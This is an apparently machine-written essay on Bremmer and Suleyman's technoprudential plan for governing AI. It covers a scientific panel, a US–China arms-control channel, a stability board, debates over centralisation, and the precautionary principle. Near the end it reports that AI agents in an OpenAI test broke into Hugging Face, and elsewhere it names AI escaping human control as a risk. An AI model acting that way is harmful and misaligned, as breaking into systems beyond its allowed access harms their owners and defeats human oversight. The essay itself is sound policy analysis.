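# The technoprudential proposal for governing AI: a scientific panel, a US–China channel and a stability board

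## What Bremmer and Suleyman proposed in August 2023

The technoprudential proposal is a plan to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through several international bodies, with AI companies taking part alongside governments. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman set it out in *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay published in the journal Foreign Affairs on 16 August 2023. Bremmer, a political scientist, was founder and president of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group and the news company GZERO Media. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and by 2023 was chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up that trained large language models and was therefore the kind of company the new bodies would have to oversee.

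Bremmer and Suleyman wrote when heads of government had only just taken up AI governance. In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, told their ministers to open talks on generative AI, which produces text and images on request. These talks became the Hiroshima AI process. In June the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The vote set Parliament's negotiating position but did not make the Act law. In July seven AI developers, including Inflection, made voluntary safety pledges. Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed the pledges but did not think they could replace binding rules.

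Also in July, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity on AI (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Bremmer and Suleyman described this as a call for a global AI watchdog, which is more specific than what Guterres said. The three bodies do very different jobs, so the speech did not settle what the new entity would do.

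Some people who had worked on AI policy for years disliked the suggestion that governments had neglected the subject until then. At a meeting with Bremmer and Suleyman in autumn 2023, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the G7, the G20 and the OECD had been working on AI governance for almost a decade. Bremmer replied that officials had been thinking about it, but that national leaders had not made it a priority. Both points can be true, but Rotenberg's somewhat weakens the essay's advice to start from scratch, since a designer could also build on existing forums.

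### The AI power paradox

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI's progress makes the problems it creates steadily harder to solve, and they called this the AI power paradox. People often expect a technology to get easier to regulate as it matures, because officials learn how it works and the industry settles down. Bremmer and Suleyman based their argument that AI would be different on four features of the technology.

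AI improves faster than legislatures can regulate it. The EU took a decade or more to produce its rules for online platforms, and in 2023 it did not expect to apply the AI Act in full until 2026, by which time the models would have changed greatly. Lawmakers also cannot write rules for abilities that nobody has foreseen, and models gain such abilities as they grow. Few people predicted that training on raw text would produce systems that compose music or solve scientific problems.

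Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Someone leaked Meta's Llama-1 model onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. A government that controls the sale of advanced chips can therefore slow the training of a powerful model, but it has little control over the model afterwards, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

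AI is also hard to regulate because the same systems can have civilian and military uses. Software that drives a car can drive a tank, and a program built to diagnose diseases might help someone create one. Regulators therefore cannot simply ban the dangerous products and leave the harmless ones alone. Military value also gives states a reason to race. Bremmer and Suleyman thought that Washington and Beijing each feared the other's lead more than they feared the technology, and that either would see a pause as unilateral disarmament.

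Finally, a handful of companies control AI outside China. They decide what models can do and who may use them, and only they understand most of what they are building. Bremmer had already called such a world "technopolar" in a 2021 article, which he summarised in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) defines a technopolar order as one in which the largest technology companies rival states as the primary players in international affairs. Eurasia Group argues that these companies are strong because they set the rules in digital space, where governments have little reach, and supply a growing share of the infrastructure that modern economies need, from cloud services to payment systems. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Bremmer admitted he was uncomfortable with states and companies governing together, but defended the idea by arguing that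 there was no time to build something better.

The four features do not support the paradox equally well. Speed and ease of copying support it well because they make regulation harder as the technology advances. Dual use is a constant difficulty that also complicated the governance of nuclear and chemical technology. Company control could become a larger or smaller obstacle, since governments can hire experts, demand access and pass laws. Bremmer and Suleyman left open whether a few large firms would keep their lead or many small developers would overtake them. This matters for institutional design because a global body can stay in direct contact with ten companies, but hardly with everyone who has downloaded a model.

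Bremmer and Suleyman also used the phrase loosely. In a television interview on the day the essay was published, Amanpour and Company's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), Bremmer explained the title by saying that private companies, not governments, held sovereignty over a technology that had become a top priority for heads of state. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) gives another version, in which AI is too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban. These are fair observations, but only the essay's version, in which AI becomes harder to govern as it advances, explains the urgency.

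### How the forecasts turned out

Much of the urgency rested on technical claims, some of which could be checked by late 2026. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, a total increase of about five billion times. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Suleyman said the starting point was a system that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari video games. This was a small research project, so the growth was measured from a low base. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group last updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Over a decade, that rate would multiply computation by about ten million, one five-hundredth of the essay's figure. The two estimates cover different years and kinds of system, so the newer one does not refute the older,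 but it is a better basis for planners to extrapolate from. Fivefold annual growth is still much faster than Moore's law, the historical pace for computer chips, which doubles every two years and gives only a 32-fold increase in a decade.

Bremmer and Suleyman underestimated how quickly leading models would be copied. They expected open-source versions to appear two or three years after the originals. The relevant systems today are open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, copy and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index of capability. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months, according to an October 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The British government's AI institute estimated a cyber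 lag of four to seven months, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These shorter lags strengthen Bremmer and Suleyman's diagnosis but make their remedy harder, because an international body that counted on two years between the first dangerous model and its free equivalent would have had about half a year.

The forecast of model size has fared worse. Bremmer and Suleyman expected models with tens of trillions of parameters within a couple of years, and more than 100 trillion within five. The largest open-weight model in July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, had 2.8 trillion, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Elon Musk announced 6 trillion for xAI's Grok 5, according to *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (IBTimes UK). Capabilities still rose quickly, so a treaty triggered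 by parameter counts would have missed much of the progress.

### Technoprudentialism

The term "technoprudential" is adapted from macroprudential regulation in finance. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system stable, while ordinary bank supervision checks whether each firm is sound. Suppose ten banks lend to home buyers in the same town. Each expects that if a borrower stops paying, it can sell the house at the usual price, and it can, as long as the other banks aren't selling too. Then the town's main employer closes, and all ten banks put houses on the market in the same month. Prices collapse, and loans that had looked safe lose money at every bank. A supervisor who saw all ten banks' books could have spotted this danger, which no bank could have found in its own.

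Technoprudentialism would apply that outlook to AI. It aims to identify and reduce risks to global stability without stifling innovation. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators assess threats to the world financial system, similarly tries to prevent crises without stopping growth. An AI counterpart to the ten banks might be a group of hospitals, power companies and lenders that all rely on the same model. Each might have tested the model for its own purposes, yet a single flaw could disable them all at once.

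Besides the idea of looking at the whole system, Bremmer borrowed from finance an example of rivals cooperating. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), a video released the day after the essay of the same main title, he pointed out that the United States, China and the Europeans work together in the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) despite their quarrels, because a collapse would spread to all of them. Eurasia Group went further and described technoprudential governance as "above" geopolitics.

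The analogy is weakest here. Rival states cooperate on financial stability because each expects to lose from a crash, but the essay itself describes Washington and Beijing as treating AI as a contest that one of them will win. They would first have to share a fear of collapse, and in 2023 neither government showed much of it. Bremmer seems to have known this. In the interview with Amanpour and Company, he said it would probably take "a few slaps in the face", meaning AI crises, before the two governments saw how much they had to work together.

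### The three bodies

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted any system for governing AI to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable (free of gaps) and targeted. They proposed at least three overlapping regimes based on these principles.

| Body | Function | Model | Participants | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global scientific panel | Evaluate the state of AI at regular intervals, assess risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy options | IPCC | Scientists, independent of governments | Advice and published reports |
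| US–China arms-control regime | Prevent an all-out AI race and slow the spread of dangerous systems | Cold War arms control | The United States and China, with a third party to propose and police guardrails | Monitoring and verification of computing hardware, above all advanced chips and data centers |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Prevent AI-related crises and respond to those that occur | FSB | A technocratic body with support from national regulators and standard-setters, in direct contact with large technology companies | Taking down extremely dangerous models, or directing national authorities to do so; stopping companies from shopping for lenient jurisdictions |

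Each part of the proposal addresses a problem that Bremmer and Suleyman identified. A scientific panel would establish the facts, because governments do not understand what AI companies are building. The United States and China need a channel between them because they are racing each other. Models will spread regardless of what the two countries agree, so a stability board would deal with the consequences.

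Bremmer and Suleyman modeled one of their three proposed bodies on arms control, although they called the comparison with nuclear weapons out of date because companies own AI systems and anyone can copy them. They applied arms control to chips and data centers, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Such inspections could limit who trains the next powerful model, but they would not affect models already in circulation, which the Geotechnology Stability Board would handle.

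The board is the boldest part of the design. The essay credits the FSB with assessing weaknesses and coordinating national authorities' responses. Its AI counterpart would have "clear authority" to remove a model from the internet, and Bremmer and Suleyman explicitly accepted that some online censorship would be necessary. They also thought Washington and Beijing could use "interventionist cybertools" to fight proliferation, but did not explain what these would be. The analogy with finance does not by itself justify such powers.

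AI companies would attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. Some matters would stay with governments alone, and states would keep a final veto over policy. Trade unions, ethicists and civil society organizations would also have seats. Bremmer and Suleyman did not think their three bodies would be enough, and expected governments to add licensing, safety tests, product registration and know-your-customer rules for suppliers.

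The details Bremmer and Suleyman left out are mostly ones a drafter would need first. They named no legal instrument, budget, voting rule or method of appointment for any of the bodies, and they did not identify the third party that would police two superpowers. They conceded that political will was lacking and that few powerful groups favored containing AI. Their essay is better read as an argument about which functions the world needs, and which precedents to base them on, than as a detailed design for the bodies.

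### How the authors restated the idea

Eurasia Group published a set of one-page summaries in the same month, and they differ from the essay. Its *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) names the scientific body the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and has the United Nations convene it. The larger difference is in who takes part in arms control. The essay's passage on that regime mentions Washington, Beijing and a third party, whereas in the summary "the US, China, and their largest technology companies" establish the monitoring and verification together. Firms whose data centers would be inspected would then help write the inspection rules. The relationship between companies and government would also differ between the two countries. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese companies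 have their own interests, but that the balance of power in China tilts much more toward the state.

In his Amanpour and Company interview, Suleyman described a much stronger panel than the one in the essay. He wanted it to have access to all the largest commercial and academic laboratories, where it would probe and audit their models, examine the training data and look for weaknesses. It would then share its findings with competing developers at home and abroad so that they could improve their own systems. Such a panel would be closer to an inspectorate than to the IPCC. The essay also proposes an audit system with direct access to core technologies, but assigns it to "regulators and other authorities" rather than to the panel. Anyone who adopts the proposal has to choose between these versions, because a company willing to brief a committee of scientists may refuse to give them access to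 its models.

In December 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman restated the proposal again in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article for F&D, the IMF's magazine. By then the UN had set up an advisory body on AI, Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for a risk-monitoring body on the IPCC's model. The article keeps the power paradox and all five principles but omits the three bodies, the word "technoprudentialism" and the comparison with the FSB.

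The authors gave no reason for the cut, and may only have lacked space, since the article is barely three pages long. But they warned that it would be a mistake to lock regulators into inflexible regimes while AI's progress remained so hard to predict. They now wanted governments to agree on a conceptual framework before building institutions, and offered the principles "as a start".

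## Choosing between one agency and several bodies

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a small number of international bodies to govern AI, at least three, with separate jobs. A single agency could instead do the research, write the rules and enforce them, or dozens of organizations could each handle a part, with nobody in charge. Governments have tried most arrangements between these extremes. They run much of trade policy through the World Trade Organization (WTO) but spread environmental policy over hundreds of agreements.

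Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick proposed one for AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that AI governance needs progress in several areas at once, that different problems call for institutions with different members, and that separate institutions can start work without a treaty.

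### The argument from different kinds of risk

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman argued that "a single governance tool is not sufficient" because AI can do many kinds of harm. Disinformation and a system that escapes human control need different remedies. Regulators should sometimes step in where companies collect data and sometimes where they sell advanced chips. Voluntary guidance will be enough for some risks, while others need strict enforcement. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that the regimes should have different mandates, levers and participants.

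This argument does not quite show that several bodies are needed, because one agency can use several tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects their sites to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The argument needs another premise, and the best candidate is that the tasks need different members. Scientists from many countries should write the assessments, two rival governments have to agree on chip inspections, and regulators and companies have to talk in a crisis. An agency with one list of members and one set of voting rules would struggle to do all three.

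In their F&D article, Bremmer and Suleyman went further and called a single governance *regime* insufficient. They contrasted AI with climate change, where policy has one overriding objective, to lower emissions. AI policy has to encourage innovation while preventing dangerous proliferation, and to seek geopolitical advantage without starting an arms race. But climate policy is a poor example for their purpose, because it suggests that the number of objectives does not determine the number of institutions. Despite its single objective, governments have given it treaties, a scientific panel, dedicated funds, UN agencies and smaller clubs of countries.

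Bremmer and Suleyman rejected the nuclear model, which was popular at the time, but did not argue at length against a world AI agency. In spring 2023, three co-founders of OpenAI had proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect and audit the most capable systems and restrict their use. Bremmer and Suleyman objected that AI is easy to copy and that companies own it. These are good reasons not to treat models like uranium, but they do not rule out a world agency with other powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists a further objection, that governments have no shared view of AI's risks comparable to their reaction to Hiroshima, but the lack of a shared view would hamper three new bodies as much as one.

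In his video on *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer said that AI institutions "can't be fragmented", and then that different needs would require very different types of institution. The two statements are compatible if by fragmentation he meant that some companies or developers would escape the rules. In that case, someone would have to check that the institutions together covered every company and developer, but the proposal does not assign that job to anyone.

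### Authority, coherence and cost

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, climate and other international regimes. They found that neither one agency nor several bodies is better in general, and that much depends on the details of the design.

A single agency usually has more authority than several separate bodies. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules, so the WTO influences even agreements it has no part in. Environmental policy has no comparable center, and its treaties can work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases that climate policy needed to restrict. Governments took almost three decades to agree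 on a correction. Separate AI bodies could conflict in a similar way if one worked to widen access to models while another tried to keep them from people who would misuse them.

Taking part in several bodies also requires more money and staff than taking part in one. Each body holds meetings, asks for reports and needs machine-learning experts, who are scarce. Rich governments can manage this more easily than poor ones or civil society groups. Participation is already very uneven. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries had joined none. Limited resources explain only part of this, since some of the groups that write AI rules choose their members.

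Existing institutions don't divide the work well either. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred of them, which found them concentrated in Europe, with little specialization. In *The AI governance regime complex* (2026), Johannes Geith, who led the survey, still describes the arrangements as new and partly overlapping. Bremmer and Suleyman's plan has an advantage over letting institutions multiply unplanned, because each of its bodies would have a distinct job.

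### Speed, forum shopping and capture

Large agreements take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. Negotiators spent three years on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which then took another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow because a few states and companies hold most of the technology and expertise. Open-weight models now follow closed ones within months, so a treaty that took as long as the 1986 trade round or the Kyoto Protocol would arrive many model generations late. Bremmer and Suleyman's three bodies would also be new, but each could start work without waiting for the other two.

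A single agency also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. With separate bodies, one can have light rules and many members while another has strict rules and few members. Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal would lose much of this advantage, because they wanted each of their regimes to operate universally, with the support of all major AI players.

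Forum shopping becomes easier as the number of bodies grows. A government that dislikes one organization can take an issue to another or found a new one. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The tactic sometimes does good, as when campaigners against landmines switched forums and won a ban.

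China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could become a rival forum of this kind. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared it with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. WAICO would admit any state without requiring shared values and would put economic development first. The researchers found no existing multilateral body that does both. In June 2026 WAICO was still mostly a plan, and they gave its formal organization one point out of five.

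WAICO offers something that Bremmer and Suleyman's design omits. Klein and Patrick listed four functions for a regime complex: scientific assessment, common standards, collective security, and a fair share of AI's benefits for poorer countries. None of Bremmer and Suleyman's three bodies is responsible for the last. Governments that want access to AI more than protection from it would therefore have a good reason to prefer WAICO. A single world agency would face the same competition, because dissatisfied states could still found another organization.

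Regulatory capture, the bending of regulation toward an industry's interests, is easier when lobbyists have only one target. But when there are several bodies, large companies can afford to send people to all of them while smaller groups can't. A single forum is also easier to block. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019. Supporters took the idea to the OECD, and in 2020 the two countries launched the Global Partnership on AI. The second forum made the launch possible, but by 2024 the organization had still not gained the authority its supporters had hoped for.

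Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralized system breaks down completely only if all its parts fail at once. That protection requires bodies that can stand in for each other, but Bremmer and Suleyman gave each body a different job. Splitting up the work this way can make a system more fragile. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of three bodies does its part 80 percent of the time and that their failures are unrelated. If any one of them could deal with a danger alone, all three would fail together less than 1 percent of the time. But if the panel has to identify the danger, the two powers have to restrain further training and the board has to remove the model, all three steps succeed only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A single agency that did the whole job 80 percent of the time would be more reliable.

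Some writers think a network suits AI better than any central authority. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, which governments, private groups and civil society managed together. Such systems let people try different rules and copy the ones that work. This is sensible for problems such as bias in hiring software, where a bad rule does limited damage and officials can change it. But Bremmer and Suleyman also worried that a single escaped model could do untold damage, and trial and error is too dangerous a way to find rules for that risk.

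Politics may settle the matter before any of these arguments do. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had no appetite for creating ambitious new institutions, or for funding them. He argues that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that it has usually taken a crisis to create major institutions, as it took the Second World War to create the United Nations. Cihon and colleagues similarly warned that a central agency might not resolve geopolitical disputes, and that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would stand in the way of something better. For now, several bodies are the safer choice, less because AI's risks differ in kind than because governments can start with small institutions and replace any that fail.

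### Existing policy and the missing convention

Marc Rotenberg, who had challenged Bremmer and Suleyman at the Council on Foreign Relations, also accused them in a letter to Foreign Affairs of ignoring a decade of AI policy. That accusation is too strong, since they discussed the EU's AI Act, the G7's talks and Britain's voluntary approach, and praised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum of companies and civil society groups. But they did not mention the OECD's 2019 AI principles or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of its member states adopted in 2021. They also left out the Global Partnership on AI, even though it began as an attempt to build a scientific panel like the one they proposed.

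In the proposal's defense, none of the existing efforts did what it called for. The OECD and UNESCO texts are not binding, and no existing body could inspect a data center or take down a dangerous model. That justifies some new institutions, but not starting from scratch. For example, anyone planning a global panel could have learned from the Global Partnership, which limited its growth by requiring members to endorse the OECD principles. Klein and Patrick expected that governments would more often extend existing institutions than create new ones.

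One World Trust, a British charity concerned with global governance, saw merit in all three bodies, but *Beyond the Paradox*, its response to the essay, called the lack of an overarching convention a "perhaps surprising omission". Bremmer and Suleyman demanded governance without gaps but did not explain how separate bodies would achieve it. The charity's models were the UN conventions on the law of the sea and on climate change. A convention of this type states common objectives, sets out the commitments needed to meet them and establishes the institutions to carry them out.

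The best objection to a convention is that it would bring back the delays that make a single agency unattractive, including the difficulty of getting treaties through the US Senate. Governments could use lighter methods at first. Klein and Patrick wanted them to agree on shared principles from the outset. Cihon and colleagues proposed regularly monitoring whether AI bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps, with the OECD or a UN board reviewing the results. These methods are quicker, but they don't oblige anyone to fill the gaps that reviewers find.

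One World Trust also thought too many treaties were weakly enforced, and it suggested exploring a world federal government, which it admitted was a distant prospect. A more practical precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is informal, but it publishes lists of countries with poor controls, and banks then tend to reduce their business there. Klein and Patrick suggested rating countries on AI similarly, to discourage companies from operating or investing in places with low standards. This could work against a small country that sheltered reckless developers. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, which have the largest AI industries and could withstand a bad rating.

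### When the panel reports a new danger

One World Trust also insisted that the bodies would have to work together well, which it thought parts of the UN failed to do. Suppose the scientific panel discovers that a newly released open-weight model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Under the essay's proposal, the panel would evaluate AI "regularly", so unless its rules allow urgent warnings, the finding might wait for the next report. The essay says the published report "could inform" international negotiations, but no government or institution would have to respond to it.

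Because the model is already public, the Geotechnology Stability Board, which can have models taken down, seems the natural body to act, but it has no duty to do so. The essay doesn't define an "extremely dangerous" model, name who decides whether this one qualifies, or set a deadline. It also suggests that the United States and China work together to limit what open-source models can teach users about biological weapons, so the board and the two governments could each wait for the other. If the board did order the removal, the country hosting the files could refuse, since states keep a final veto. The essay provides no next step if a country refuses, and people would go on copying the model in the meantime.

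The essay's proposal would not require anyone to act on the panel's warning. Bremmer and Suleyman did want developers to bear the burden of proving their systems safe, but that requirement would apply to developers, not to the three bodies. They wrote that the institutions could achieve a great deal by "working together", but did not specify what each would be obliged to do for the others.

Something similar happened in September 2026, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On a Monday in September, the new UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Guterres called for "responsible pacing"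 of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

The warning got attention within hours, but the responses were declarations, speeches and requests. No international body had the job of turning the panel's finding into a decision. Washington and Beijing agreed that month to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents, but a line between two governments provides no guidance to other countries on what to do.

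A drafter could close part of this gap without a convention. Each body's founding document could state who receives an urgent finding and give the recipient a fixed number of days to act or publish its reasons for not acting. If the recipient did neither, the case would pass to another named body. Such a rule could not compel the United States or China to do anything, but a government ignoring a warning would at least have to do so openly.

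## Setting the principles: precaution, agility, inclusiveness, no gaps, and targeted rules

Bremmer and Suleyman meant the five principles in *The AI power paradox* to help policymakers write more detailed rules as AI evolved.

| Principle | Bremmer and Suleyman's reason | What a regulator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | AI's worst harms could be enormous and irreversible | Act before harm occurs, and make developers prove that their systems are safe |
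| Agile | AI changes faster than public institutions do | Review rules often and correct the ones that stop working |
| Inclusive | Governments neither understand nor control AI | Involve everyone whose cooperation the rules depend on, including companies |
| Impermeable | One dangerous model could do damage everywhere | Cover every country and every stage of production, from chips to end use |
| Targeted | A general-purpose technology causes many kinds of harm | Keep an up-to-date catalogue of harms and choose a tool for each |

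Agility, inclusiveness and targeting are easy to accept in the abstract but take work to put into practice. The catalogue of harms would have to separate problems that AI makes worse, such as violations of privacy, from problems that it creates. It would also have to cover indirect effects, which officials can't assess without staff who can examine the models. One World Trust wanted agile regulators to review their principles as well as their rules. It also took inclusiveness to mean bringing in developing and authoritarian countries, and pointed out that a vote is of limited use to a government without AI experts.

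Precaution and impermeability are more demanding. Precaution could keep a useful system off the market because its developer cannot prove it is safe, and impermeability would require nearly every government to cooperate.

### Precaution and irreversible harm

Bremmer and Suleyman called precaution perhaps the most vital of the five principles. They argued that overly strict rules would deprive people of AI's benefits, which could be very large, while overly lenient ones would risk a catastrophe. They thought leniency was the worse mistake because nobody knows how large some of the harms could be or whether they could be reversed. A government can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, but it cannot undo the release of an engineered virus. They also favored acting early because AI might weaken democracy in some countries and so make it harder to pass rules later.

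The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) showed in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that precautionary principles vary widely in strength. Weak versions hold that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable protection. Sunstein thought no reasonable person could object to the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Strong versions call for strict regulation even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Some also reverse the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists and scientists issued in 1998, places it on whoever proposes a risky activity. Bremmer and Suleyman placed it on AI developers, although they did not want regulation regardless of cost.

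Sunstein rejected strong versions of the precautionary principle because, taken seriously, they would forbid everything, including regulation, which creates risks of its own. A government that requires long trials of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid both the power station and the ban. Sunstein argued that people overlook this because they notice the losses a new technology might cause more readily than the gains they would miss without it.

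The same is true of AI. A rule that held back a dangerous model for a year might also delay a treatment that the model would have helped to discover, and the deaths of patients who needed it that year would be irreversible too. Irreversibility is therefore not enough for Bremmer and Suleyman's argument. They must also assume that the worst results of releasing AI too early are far worse than the worst results of releasing it too late. This is plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but much less so for hiring software.

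Sunstein returned to the subject, this time with AI in mind, in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with measurable odds from situations in which nobody can work out the odds. In the second case, a regulator might use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrowed an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and under option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely you are to be shot, B is the better choice.

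Gardiner's example works because the extra $50 hardly matters. Sunstein objected that AI is different, since eliminating its worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Following the maximin rule can also lead to absurd decisions. Suppose a new technology would bring in $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would ban it.

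Even so, Sunstein's conclusion was fairly close to Bremmer and Suleyman's. He thought regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much they would give up by guarding against it. He considered strong protective measures reasonable when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown and it would be unwise to wait for more evidence. He named AI as one such case.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, went further and called AI a prime example of a technology that suits the maximin rule. He cited a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. But maximin is a rule for unknown odds, and regulators who trusted that figure would not need it, because a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to act. If they distrusted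 the figure, they would have to weigh uncertain harms against uncertain benefits, and Tokson accepted that the result could favor not regulating. His more modest point, that governments should not wait for exact numbers before they act, is harder to dispute.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted developers and owners to bear the burden of proving that an AI system is "safe above some reasonable threshold". This could mean that only systems above a certain level of capability need proof, or that the proof has to show a certain level of safety. A regulator would need to set both levels, neither of which Bremmer and Suleyman specified. Sunstein wrote about the Wingspread Declaration that everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show, and the same is true for AI.

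Suppose a regulator requires a developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts to misuse it. The developer would have to run about 30,000 tests without a failure. Running that many tests is feasible for software, but the results prove little if attackers try methods that the testers did not think of. A model that passed could still fail up to 100 times in every million attempts, which would be tolerable for bad legal advice but not for instructions on making a virus.

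The essay also leaves open who would set the threshold. Developers know their systems best but profit from a low threshold. Scientists can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. Because that decision is political, governments should set the threshold, with scientists advising them on whether a developer's evidence is good enough.

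The threshold also determines whether precaution can work without choking off innovation. A safety case costing $10 million (an invented figure) would add 1 percent to a billion-dollar training budget, but a start-up with $5 million could not afford it. One World Trust supported placing the burden on developers even if this raised barriers to entry that favored the largest technology companies. Bremmer and Suleyman said they did not want to stifle start-ups, which suggests a capability threshold high enough to exempt most of them.

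Sunstein's advice on weak precaution would also help. He suggested matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm would lead to more research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls. Only developers of systems with well-documented dangers would then face strict rules. But the evidence may arrive too late, as Bremmer and Suleyman feared, so a regulator would have to start with stronger measures for harms that could kill very large numbers of people.

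The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a more basic objection in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). The paper argues that risk-management frameworks derived from the precautionary principle do not suit generative models, and that regulators would do better with rules for specific applications. Such rules work well for AI in hospitals or banks, where an existing regulator can watch how people use it. But they would not stop someone from misusing a general model in private, so they cannot replace safety requirements for the model itself.

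### What developers have to prove under the EU AI Act

The EU has put part of this into law. Since August 2025, companies developing the most advanced models have had to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers such models could create. The Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

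The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code. It can require a developer to reduce risks or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, and that the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

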